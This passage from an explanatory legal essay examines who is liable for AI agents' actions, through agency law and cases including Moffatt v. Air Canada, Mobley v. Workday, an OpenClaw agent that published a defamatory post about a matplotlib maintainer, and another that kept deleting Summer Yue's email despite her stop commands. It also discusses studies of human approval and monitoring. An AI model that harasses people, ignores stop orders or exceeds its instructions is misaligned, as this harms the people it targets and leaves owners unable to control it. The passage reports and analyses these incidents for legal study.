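The last definition is the best for Elena and the riskiest for the wholesaler, which cannot see her instructions. A buyer who regretted an order could claim that the agent had misread the request. A wholesaler that accepted this definition would be wise to require a signed record of each instruction, like those that Google's payment protocol keeps.

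The draft also lets the parties choose among four options for what happens after an unexpected outcome. Under the first, the user is not bound. Under the second, the user must object promptly, and the two firms then review the order and may agree to drop it, so Elena would need the wholesaler's consent. Under the third, a user who gives prompt notice is not bound but may choose to keep the bargain. Under the fourth, the user is not bound unless they fail to give prompt notice.

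The options that require notice suit people who were asleep. Without such a term, Elena's practical chance of stopping the order ended when the lorry left at 6:00, an hour before she woke. With such a term, her deadline depends on what counts as prompt, and an email at 7:10 should meet it. The wholesaler would then have to get 100 printers back, but it could avoid that cost by holding unusually large orders until someone at the customer's firm is awake to confirm them.

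## Air Canada's chatbot and the law of agency

Elena's wholesaler knew whose order it was filling, but someone who asks a company's chatbot a question may get an answer that nobody at the company has read, and may act on it within minutes. When a statement is misleading, the operator is whoever the law treats as having made it.

### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers lower fares to people who travel because a close relative has died. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that the website's chatbot told customers who had "already travelled" that they could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of getting their ticket. But the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it accepted no such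 claims after the trip.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link, and the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on written evidence alone.

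Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, such as a note in *Law at the Speed of AI*, attribute the separate-entity claim to the airline, but the words are Rivers's. The airline's actual argument was in one way odder, because companies are normally responsible for what their employees tell customers.

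Rivers held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 (Canadian) in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced ones. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay $812.02. The damages should have been $20 higher, because on the tribunal's own figures the two tickets cost $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the first reduced fare comes to $464.23 with taxes, not $474.23.

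### Whose carelessness?

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the other side owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The carelessness is the company's own, so Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot had authority to speak for Air Canada, a question that might have come first in a dispute about a sales agent. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step, since earlier law had concerned tools that people programmed in advance.

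Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he did not identify a particular careless act. That was fair because the airline gave the tribunal almost no evidence, and none about how the chatbot worked. If Air Canada had proved that it tested the chatbot on 10,000 questions and corrected every error it found, a judge might have decided that it had been careful enough, and Moffatt would then have lost.

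If an employee had carelessly given the same answer by telephone, the airline would have been liable however well it had trained the employee, because employers are liable for their employees' carelessness. A company that replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot could therefore leave its customers with weaker claims.

In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision a low-level one that analysed the problem "only rather superficially", though probably the first of many such cases. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

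Air Canada may have had a chance to correct Moffatt's misunderstanding before the trip. According to Moffatt, an employee gave the size of the discount by telephone on 11 November, but there is no evidence that the employee said whether customers could claim it after travelling. Before that call, the airline could have made the chatbot quote its bereavement page or send refund questions to staff. The airline's best point is that Moffatt could have followed the link, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

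### Consent, control and authority

Agency law makes an employer responsible for the person on the telephone. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which US judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which one person acts for another and under their control, with both parties' consent. Control means the right to give instructions, including after the work has started, and to end the arrangement. According to the Restatement's comments, a principal keeps this right even if they never use it or are far from the agent.

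Suppose Elena had asked an employee, Farid, to buy the 10 printers for no more than $150 each, and Farid had ordered 100.

Farid's **actual authority** depends on what he reasonably believes Elena wants. He had authority to buy 10. If her handwriting made the 10 look like 100, he may have had authority to buy 100, because he would have reasonably believed she wanted that many.

**Apparent authority** depends on what the wholesaler reasonably believes, and that belief must come from something Elena did. If she had told the wholesaler that Farid handled the firm's purchasing, she might have to accept an order she had privately forbidden. Her firm's history of buying one or two printers at a time would weaken the wholesaler's case here too.

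Elena can also approve the order afterwards, which lawyers call **ratification**. If she learns on Monday what Farid did and then sells the 90 spare printers at a profit, the order counts as though Farid had authority all along. She must know the important facts first, so signing for a delivery that she thinks contains 10 printers does not ratify an order for 100.

An employer's liability for injuries doesn't depend on authority. If Farid carelessly reverses the firm's van into a pedestrian while collecting the printers, the firm is liable, even if Elena hired and trained him carefully. This rule covers employees while they are doing their jobs, but it doesn't usually cover independent contractors, such as a courier company, because the customer doesn't control how they work.

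Farid remains legally responsible either way. If he had no authority, the wholesaler can usually sue him for acting as though he did. If the firm has to keep the printers, Elena can sue him for ignoring her instructions.

### A program as its user's instrument

An AI agent in Farid's place has no such responsibility. Under the Restatement's comments, only a person, meaning someone who can hold legal rights and owe legal duties, can be a principal or a legal agent. Programs at present are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways neither their designer nor their user anticipated. This fits the definition of agency, since a program cannot consent to the relationship, owe its user loyalty or pay damages. The Ninth Circuit relied on a similar idea when it called Perplexity's Assistant a tool, not a person.

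Treating the program as an instrument is hard on users in some cases and easy on them in others:

| What happens | If an employee did it | If the user's program did it |
|---|---|---|
| An order for 100 printers instead of 10 | The firm must keep to it only if the employee had actual or apparent authority, or the firm ratified it | It is the firm's own order, though the law of mistake may undo it |
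| A careless act that injures somebody | The firm pays, even if it was careful itself | The firm usually pays only if it was careless itself |
| Who else may have to pay | The employee | Perhaps the developer |

For orders, the user is worse off than an employer, because the user cannot argue that the program exceeded its authority when it has none. The UNCITRAL model law reaches much the same result by attributing a system's actions to whoever uses it. For injuries, the user is better off, because an employer answers for an employee's carelessness and a program cannot be careless. The victim has to show that a person, either the user or someone at the developer, did something wrong, or that the product was defective.

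### Workday and the employers who use its software

The law can treat a software company, though not its software, as an agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applicants. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them, and that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

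The federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be an agent in this sense if employers hand it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. It made no difference that Workday did the task with software instead of staff. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. In that case the employer makes the decision, and the company that made the spreadsheet program takes no part in it.

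At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew about this. If the employers did not know and the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin thought the phrase "any agent" was there to prevent this.

Under the Restatement, a principal's right of control helps to make someone a legal agent. Lin, however, noted that Mobley had not alleged that employers tightly controlled Workday's tools, and she treated this as a reason to hold Workday liable. An employer with tight control over a supervisor will stop the supervisor from discriminating to protect itself, so suing the supervisor as well adds little. An employer that can't see how Workday's software ranks people can't stop discrimination in the same way. Lin's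 view is compatible with the Restatement if employers can instruct Workday and switch off its features without understanding them. If they cannot instruct it at all, Lin's definition of "agent" is broader than the Restatement's.

Lin was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. No court has yet found that Workday was any employer's agent. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in May 2025 she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants who might join the age claim, but left Workday free to argue later that their situations were too different. According to HR Dive, she ruled in 2026 that job applicants may sue over tools that disproportionately reject older people, even if no one intended this. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she refused to let Workday appeal that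 ruling immediately.

Another ruling, in June 2026, concerned California's own discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law a company in Workday's position is directly liable for its own part in hiring, and that applicants don't first have to establish that its customers are liable.

Workday says it only sells software and did not itself turn anyone down, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November it asked Lin to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class actions on the other claims. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that a court can only decide job by job whether it was an agent, because each employer turns on and configures the features, and the employer's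 own recruiters decide whom to reject.

That is a reasonable reading of agency law, since one employer may have handed over the decision while another ignored the scores. But few people would sue over one lost job if they had to prove how one employer had used the software. Proof is already difficult. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Law360 reports that the judge ruled in June that attorney–client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data.

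### Supervising less to pay less

Lin was concerned that employers could avoid responsibility by handing decisions to software. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that users may have a similar incentive. If liability for harm depends on how much control the principal exercises, a user may escape liability by supervising less.

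Suppose Grace manages rented flats and uses an AI agent that sends tenants 200 replies a week. One reply in 1,000 contains an error that costs a tenant $1,000, such as a wrong deadline for challenging a rent increase. The average harm is therefore $200 a week. Checking each reply before it goes out takes two minutes, which at $24 an hour costs Grace $160 a week, and would catch nine errors in ten. Checking prevents $180 of harm for $160, so it is worth doing. (All the numbers are invented.)

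| Rule | Grace's weekly cost if she checks | If she doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only if she supervises the agent | $160 + $20 = $180 | $0 |
| Liable if she is careless, and not checking is careless | $160 | $200 |
| Liable for every error | $160 + $20 = $180 | $200 |

Under the first rule, Grace saves $180 a week by not checking, and her tenants lose the full $200 instead of nothing. Under either of the other rules, she saves money by checking.

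No court applies the first rule so crudely. An employer who never supervises the staff is still liable for their carelessness, because the right to control them is enough. Failing to supervise can also be careless. But users can give up the right to control itself, for instance by hiring an outside firm whose methods they do not control. This does not protect employers from liability under discrimination law, because they keep their duties when they delegate hiring.

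Copyright law makes it harder to hold users liable for what their agents do. In *Operational Agency*, Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent starts several helper programs, which copy protected material on a large scale. One way to hold the user liable requires that they had the "right and ability to supervise" the copying. A user who launched the agent and left may have had neither, and the request itself was innocent.

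### Objective standards for risky agents

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that programs lack intentions in the human sense, so people may escape liability that depends on intention by using a program. They would therefore apply objective standards to the people and companies behind the program. A court could require them to take reasonable care, presume that they intended the foreseeable consequences of what they did, or hold them strictly liable, without proof of fault. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

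This would close the gap left by Rivers's decision. A judge could compare the chatbot's answer with what a reasonably careful employee would have told Moffatt. An employee who contradicted the airline's published policy would have been careless, so the airline would be liable however many tests it had run. Grace would gain nothing by not reading the replies, because the standard would apply to them either way.

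It is less clear whether a judge should assess one reply or the whole record. Suppose a human assistant would make five such errors in 1,000 replies and the AI agent would make one. Grace could argue that choosing the agent was reasonable because it makes fewer errors overall. But an employer can't defend a human assistant's careless reply by showing that the assistant is usually right. Judging each software reply the same way comes close to strict liability for this kind of error.

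That would be fair to Grace. She would pay tenants an average of $200 a week for the agent's errors and $1,000 for the assistant's, so she would still have good reason to switch to the safer software.

The proposal is harder to apply to cases like Workday's, where several companies had some part in the outcome. Ayres and Balkin would use the law to give each company in the chain an incentive to reduce risk, but a judge would still have to divide liability among them. The proposal also suits damages better than criminal punishment. If a court presumed that Ben intended every break-in he could foresee, he would be guilty the next time his agent broke in. Carol might be guilty too, once everyone knows that agents sometimes do this. Justice Murphy's objection to convicting people with no consciousness of wrongdoing would fully apply to her.

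### California's ban on blaming the AI

A non-profit is citing a section of California's Civil Code, created by Assembly Bill 316, against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. The section bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from blaming the system's autonomy. The argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada would therefore fail in California, and the court would not need to discuss chatbots.

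The argument rarely succeeds anyway, and defendants keep most of the better ones. They can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's fault. Grace can't argue that the AI sent the wrong deadline by itself, but she can argue that she bought a reputable product and had no reason to expect such an error. That will be easier to argue if she has never read the agent's replies, so the statute doesn't remove the incentive to supervise less.

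*Law at the Speed of AI* contains a good answer to Grace. Negligence law requires a person to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. Reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions are now common enough that a deployer ought to know of the risk, so the deployer should have foreseen that an agent might act unpredictably. If a court accepted this, Assembly Bill 316 would be much more effective, because defendants could not revive the argument it forbids by claiming that the harm was unforeseeable. The tenant would still have to show that Grace had failed to take a reasonable precaution.

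A similar ban has more effect where the victim doesn't have to prove fault. In Connecticut, an employer's use of automated hiring technology has been no defence to a discrimination claim since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but doesn't have to. In a claim that a tool disproportionately rejects older applicants, the employer's intentions don't matter, so an employer that cannot blame the software has to defend the tool itself.

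### An agency that everyone knows is fictional

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an AI system as if it had a kind of agency, which they call operational agency, to find the people at fault. They describe this as a "permeable legal fiction" because a court is supposed to look through it. The software gets no legal personality and never becomes a defendant.

The court would examine how the system pursues goals, how it predicts results and what safety measures it has, as substitutes for intent, foresight and a standard of care. It would then draw a graph of how developers, companies that adapted the model, deployers, users and other programs influenced the outcome, and use it to divide the blame. In the market-research example, if the records showed that the agent had identified the material as protected and copied it anyway because nobody had given it a rule against doing so, the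 court would trace the missing rule to whoever was responsible for the agent's safety measures, probably the developer.

This partly answers Kolt's concern, because a user's decision to switch off approval requests would appear in the graph as a cause of the harm and would not be a reason to leave the user out of the graph.

The method is better at finding a developer's fault than a user's. Anita, Ben and Carol used the same AI agent, and it did the same things for each of them on the night in question, so examining its goals, predictions and safety measures would give the same result for all three. They differ in what they asked for and what they already knew, and courts can examine that without a legal fiction.

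Courts would also need records that show what a company knew about its system. Workday's tests are that sort of evidence, but privilege keeps them from the applicants' lawyers.

Fuller worried about fictions that people believe, but this is less pressing here because Mukherjee and Chang are open about theirs. Still, a juror who hears for several days about a program's goals and foresight may start to blame the program. A judge could avoid this by telling jurors plainly that an AI system's records and design are evidence of what the people behind it intended, foresaw and neglected.

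### The slave's fund

Mukherjee and Chang's oldest precedent comes from Roman law. It treated enslaved people as property without legal personality, but many of them ran businesses. A master could give a slave a fund to manage, called the *peculium*. Creditors could not rely on a claim against the slave, so Roman magistrates gave them claims against the master. The master was liable in full if he had ordered the transaction, but only up to the fund's value if the transaction merely concerned managing the fund.

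Suppose Elena had given her AI agent an account with $2,000, and the wholesaler had shipped the printers on credit. Under a rule like the Roman one, she would owe the full $1,500 for the 10 printers she ordered. For the other 90, she would owe at most what was in the account. The wholesaler could protect itself by checking the balance before shipping, which is easier than finding out what Elena told her agent or how closely she was watching it.

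Elena could not reduce her liability by ceasing to supervise the agent, only by entrusting less money to it, which would also reduce what it could spend. But users who are fully liable for what they order have a reason to give vague instructions. If Elena had told the agent to "get whatever the office needs", she could claim that she had ordered nothing in particular and owed no more than the money she had entrusted to it. A court could prevent this by treating a broad instruction as an order for anything that reasonably fits it.

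The limit works much better for purchases than for accidents and break-ins. Carol's agent disabled the wholesaler's database for a morning, and the damage had nothing to do with how much money she had given it. A user could put $50 in the agent's account, give it access to a hospital's computers and risk only the $50. Under a separate Roman rule for wrongs that slaves committed, the master could pay the damages or hand over the slave, but handing over a copy of a program would not compensate the victim.

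A legislature that wanted a Roman limit for AI agents would therefore have to set the size of the fund itself, based on the harm an agent could do with the access it has. Compulsory car insurance is similar. Drivers must have cover before they drive on the road, and the minimum doesn't depend on what they paid for the car.

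## Two OpenClaw agents whose owners were not in control

A state can require car insurance because a number plate links each car to its owner. An AI agent on a home computer has no equivalent, and its owner may not be watching it. Two OpenClaw agents caused trouble in February 2026. One had an anonymous owner who mostly left it alone, and the other had an owner who was watching but could not make it stop.

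Both ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run an AI agent continuously on their own machines. The owner connects the agent to an AI model, gives it accounts such as email, and sends it instructions by chat. A text file called SOUL.md describes the personality the agent should adopt, and by default the agent may rewrite the file. By that February, people had put the software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of the first victim's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). No company runs these agents centrally, so none can switch them all off.

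Below, "owner" means the person who set up an agent. Many accounts call this person the operator, but whether the law would is a separate question.

### Fifty-nine hours on GitHub

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. The maintainers had been receiving so much poor AI-written code that they accepted new code only if a human could show an understanding of it. In February an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code. Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent's and closed the proposal.

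The agent responded with a 1,100-word blog post, dated 11 February, and linked to it in the discussion. In the post, it accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity and of protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the agent used personal information from around the internet and presented invented details as facts.

Shambaugh collected the account's activity records to find out whether a person had been at the keyboard. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up on his blog, The Shamblog, reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this stretch. The agent published an apology before the stretch ended, but the attack stayed online.

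This is good evidence that a program was running the account, since a person would have had to sleep. It is weaker evidence that nobody told the program what to write. An owner could type "write something angry about him" in less than a minute, and that message would not appear in GitHub's records.

### The owner's account

The owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack and described MJ Rathbun as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the owner's personal data. The owner switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

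The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs, check for replies and blog frequently. After that, most of their messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the usual reply was "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. They said that when the agent reported the criticism that followed, they told it only to act more professionally. One part of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably because the owner left out a "not".

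SOUL.md described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, to support free speech, and not to "be an asshole". It had no instruction to attack anyone. The owner did not know when some of the lines had appeared, so the agent may have added them.

Shambaugh weighed the evidence in a later post on The Shamblog and gave odds for three explanations, which would put the owner in different legal positions:

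| What happened | Shambaugh's odds | The owner's position |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack by itself | 75% | Responsible, if at all, for careless set-up or supervision |
| The owner ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | Responsible for a deliberate attack |
| A person wrote it while posing as an AI | 5% | The author |

These odds are one person's judgement, and they rest partly on the account of an owner who had good reason to play down their role. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might well publish such a piece on its own, but pointed out that an owner could easily prompt one to do so.

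### Who published the attack?

In defamation law, the operator is the publisher, meaning whoever communicates the damaging statement to someone other than its subject. GitHub hosted the post, but a US statute prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users write. The companies behind the models are also unlikely defendants. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, partly because the host had not shown that the company was careless. In this case, it is also unclear whose model wrote the post.

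The owner is the remaining candidate. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US law on civil wrongs, a person can publish a statement intentionally or negligently. The owner meant the agent to publish posts, though perhaps not this one. Similarly, Morris meant his worm to enter computers but did not expect the damage it caused. A court would therefore probably treat the owner as the publisher even if no human read the post before it appeared.

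Fault is harder to establish. In the US, a private person must usually show that the publisher was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. A public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Shambaugh was probably a private person, since few people know who maintains a charting library. Most of his fame came from the attack, and defendants cannot turn someone into a public figure by defaming them.

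A jury could well find the owner negligent. They let a program publish posts about real people and told it to stand its ground and not to ask first, when reading each post would have taken a few minutes. The owner's best defence is that nobody could have expected this, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier case of its kind. Later owners will not have that defence, because this case is now known.

If Shambaugh did count as a public figure, the claim would probably fail, because someone who has not read a post can hardly doubt that it is true. Like the rules that worried Kolt, this rule gives people a reason not to check what their agents write.

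The owner's position became worse once the agent had reported the criticism. US courts have sometimes held people responsible for defamatory notices they knowingly left on their walls. An owner who read the attack and left it up might be responsible for the same reason. The owner could evidently change the blog, since they later posted their account there, and deleting the attack would have taken about a minute. Each new reader added to the harm, so deleting it on any of the six days would have prevented further harm.

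Shambaugh would also need to identify false statements of fact. US law protects opinions, such as calling somebody insecure, but invented details about what he had done could count. In England he would not have to prove negligence, but he would have to show serious harm to his reputation, which he thinks he mostly prevented by publishing his own account the same day. Even so, about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

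### A publisher whom nobody can name

The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* still lists the person responsible as "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun". Before the owner came forward, Shambaugh wrote that deployers are responsible for their agents in theory, but in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer an agent is running on.

That is too pessimistic, because a claimant in the US can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order companies to hand over records. GitHub may have an email address and the IP addresses the account connected from, and companies that sell access to models usually know who pays them. Using several companies kept any one of them from seeing all of the agent's work, but it did not hide who was paying. Shambaugh also found clues to the owner's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

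The process is slow and expensive, though. To protect anonymous speech, many US courts require evidence that a claim is sound before they unmask a defendant. In some states, the claimant has only a year to sue. A determined owner could avoid being identified by using a throwaway email address, a service that hides their internet address, and a free model running on their own machine.

Even when the owner is hidden, attribution gives a court a reason to order disclosure of the records, and it prevents an owner who is found later from blaming the software. But it does little to deter someone who expects to stay hidden. If a judgment would cost the owner $20,000 and the chance of being found is 1 in 100, their expected loss is only $200, which may not be enough to make them read what their agent writes.

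Shambaugh got much of what he wanted without going to court. He had offered the owner anonymity, and the owner supplied SOUL.md and an apology. He then asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. This worked because the owner was willing to talk, and someone who had set up an agent to harass people would not be.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue led alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta Superintelligence Labs. For weeks an OpenClaw agent had sorted a test inbox for her without trouble, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so.

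Willison recounts what happened, quoting Yue's posts of 23 February and describing her screenshot. The real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working with it, and Yue's instruction to wait was lost. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it again in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out her old mail. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that in a later screenshot she told the agent it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer.

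All of this comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. They are consistent with each other, and she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her.

The timing test gives different answers for different emails. Suppose the agent started deleting at 6:00 and Yue noticed at once. She needed a minute to judge, as her 6:01 message suggests, and then five minutes (an invented figure) to reach the Mac and stop the program.

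| What Yue was trying to save | Time she needed | Limit | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any email, by messaging from her phone | Unlimited, because the command never worked | Any | No |
| An email the agent would delete at 6:03, by running to the Mac | 6 min | 3 min | No |
| An email the agent would delete at 6:30, by running to the Mac | 6 min | 30 min | Yes |
| An email already in the trash, by restoring it | Perhaps an hour | 30 days | Yes |

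The last row assumes that the agent only moved messages to the trash, as one of its commands suggests, and that her email service kept them there for the usual 30 days. In that case she could have restored them, and the harm was limited to an unpleasant evening. Emails that an agent sends can't be undone this way.

Yue's phone messages went to the same program she was trying to stop, an arrangement that the international code for autonomous ships forbids. Killing the processes was an independent override, but only someone at the computer could do it.

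Yue could also have set a safer limit beforehand by giving the agent an account that could read mail but not delete it. Compaction could not have changed that limit, but her instruction to the model, "Don't do anything until I tell you," could be lost or misread. Weeks of success on a small inbox gave her no reason to suspect that her control was weaker than it looked.

Yue's case raised no legal dispute because she was both the owner and the victim. If the inbox had belonged to a client, a court that treated the agent as her instrument would probably find that she had deleted the client's mail, just as it would find that MJ Rathbun's owner had published the attack. Yue ran to stop her agent, while Rathbun's owner left that agent running for six days, but this difference would matter only when the court considered who had been careless.

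### How closely people watch their agents

Two incidents cannot show how owners usually behave. The largest measurements come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which Anthropic published five days before Yue's posts. It draws on whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, and on a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

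The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The threshold for the longest one in 1,000 turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell a little.

By default, Claude Code users had to approve each action, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. New users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did it in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that people keep supervising as they gain trust, but watch for trouble instead of checking each step.

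That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption also shows only that the user was there at that moment. In the other 91 per cent of turns, the user may have been watching and satisfied, or may have been away, and the data would look the same.

In the sample of other companies' agents, about 73 per cent of the actions seemed to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 per cent) than for very simple ones (87 per cent), so there was less supervision where mistakes were harder to spot. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications, and the researchers' checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there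 was none. They therefore treat the figures for human involvement as upper limits.

The study covers one company's models, and nearly half of the sampled actions were software engineering, where a user can test the result. It could not link actions by other companies' agents into sessions, so it cannot show how long those agents ran alone. It ended just as OpenClaw was becoming popular. A Claude Code user typically sits at the screen where the agent is working, whereas MJ Rathbun's owner had asked the agent to blog so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages. The study counts approvals and interruptions but does not show whether they came in time to prevent mistakes.

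A later experiment tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when an agent asks for approval. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic described a test in which 1,053 paid developers worked with an agent that asked for permission as it worked. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it. Auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions, would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands.

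Paid testers may be less careful than people with their own files at stake, and Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published the result. But the gap is too large for these reasons to fully explain. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a related figure, that users approve 93 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because most requests are harmless. The experiment is more informative because the right answer was always to refuse.

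Asking a person to confirm everything that auto mode lets through would not help much. If people caught 13.6 per cent of the 11 per cent that it misses, the total blocked would rise from 89 to about 90.5 per cent. People would probably do better if the software showed them only a few doubtful actions, because fewer requests would tire them less.

These results are a reason to rely less on approval steps for protection, including the one in ChatGPT Wallet. A click shows that somebody was present and could have refused, which is enough for a court that only needs to know whose order it was. It is weak evidence that the person evaluated the action, so a court deciding whether a user was careless should also look at how many requests they had to answer and what each one showed. Anthropic likewise advises regulators not to require approval of every action, and to focus on whether people can monitor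 agents and step in. The experiment supports this advice, although it is also in Anthropic's interest.

### Registering agents to a person

Shambaugh proposes that agents should be identifiable and traceable to their owners, and that platforms should have to enforce this. The closest government plan to this is Estonia's, announced in June 2026. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, explains that it extends the country's existing system of digital identity and delegated authority to software that acts for people. The plan does not make agents legal persons, despite headlines about legal rights for bots.

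Under Estonia’s plan, a person could register an "agent code" linked to them, and authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. The government first meant to let companies register too, and to allow several agents per person, but narrowed this to one agent per individual. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and advised ministries not to approve the draft, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). One of its managers argued that an agent would also need authentication as strong as a national ID card. Otherwise, a thief who took over a registered agent could act with its owner's authority. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November.

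A register like this would help honest users. A bank that received a request with an agent code would know that a program had sent it and whose program it was. Existing technical standards do not establish this. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A register would not show what the owner had told the agent, so it could not have settled whether MJ Rathbun's owner ordered the attack.

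One objection to registration is that an owner who wants to stay hidden will not register. Registering might raise an owner's chance of being found from 1 in 100 to 90 in 100, which would raise the expected cost of a $20,000 judgment from $200 to $18,000. For an owner who plans to harass people and does not register, the expected cost would stay at $200. Careless owners are still worth reaching, and Shambaugh thinks his attacker's owner was probably careless. But that owner had also tried to keep any one company from seeing all of the agent's activity, and probably would not have joined a government registry.

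A stronger version requires agents to register before they get access. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) summarises a proposal for a "digital collar" that would identify an agent's capabilities and the person responsible for it, combined with limits on network access. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. This should work well for banks and shops, which already know their customers and could refuse an agent without a code.

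Registering agents would work less well on an open site such as GitHub. Police can see that a car has no number plate, but an unregistered agent can pass for a person, as Perplexity's Assistant did when its browser sent the same label as Chrome. Shambaugh recognised MJ Rathbun partly because its profile made it fairly obvious that it was an agent. To keep out disguised agents, a site would have to make every human prove who they are, and many people have good reasons to write anonymously. Volunteers who fix a charting library in their spare time might leave rather than identify themselves.

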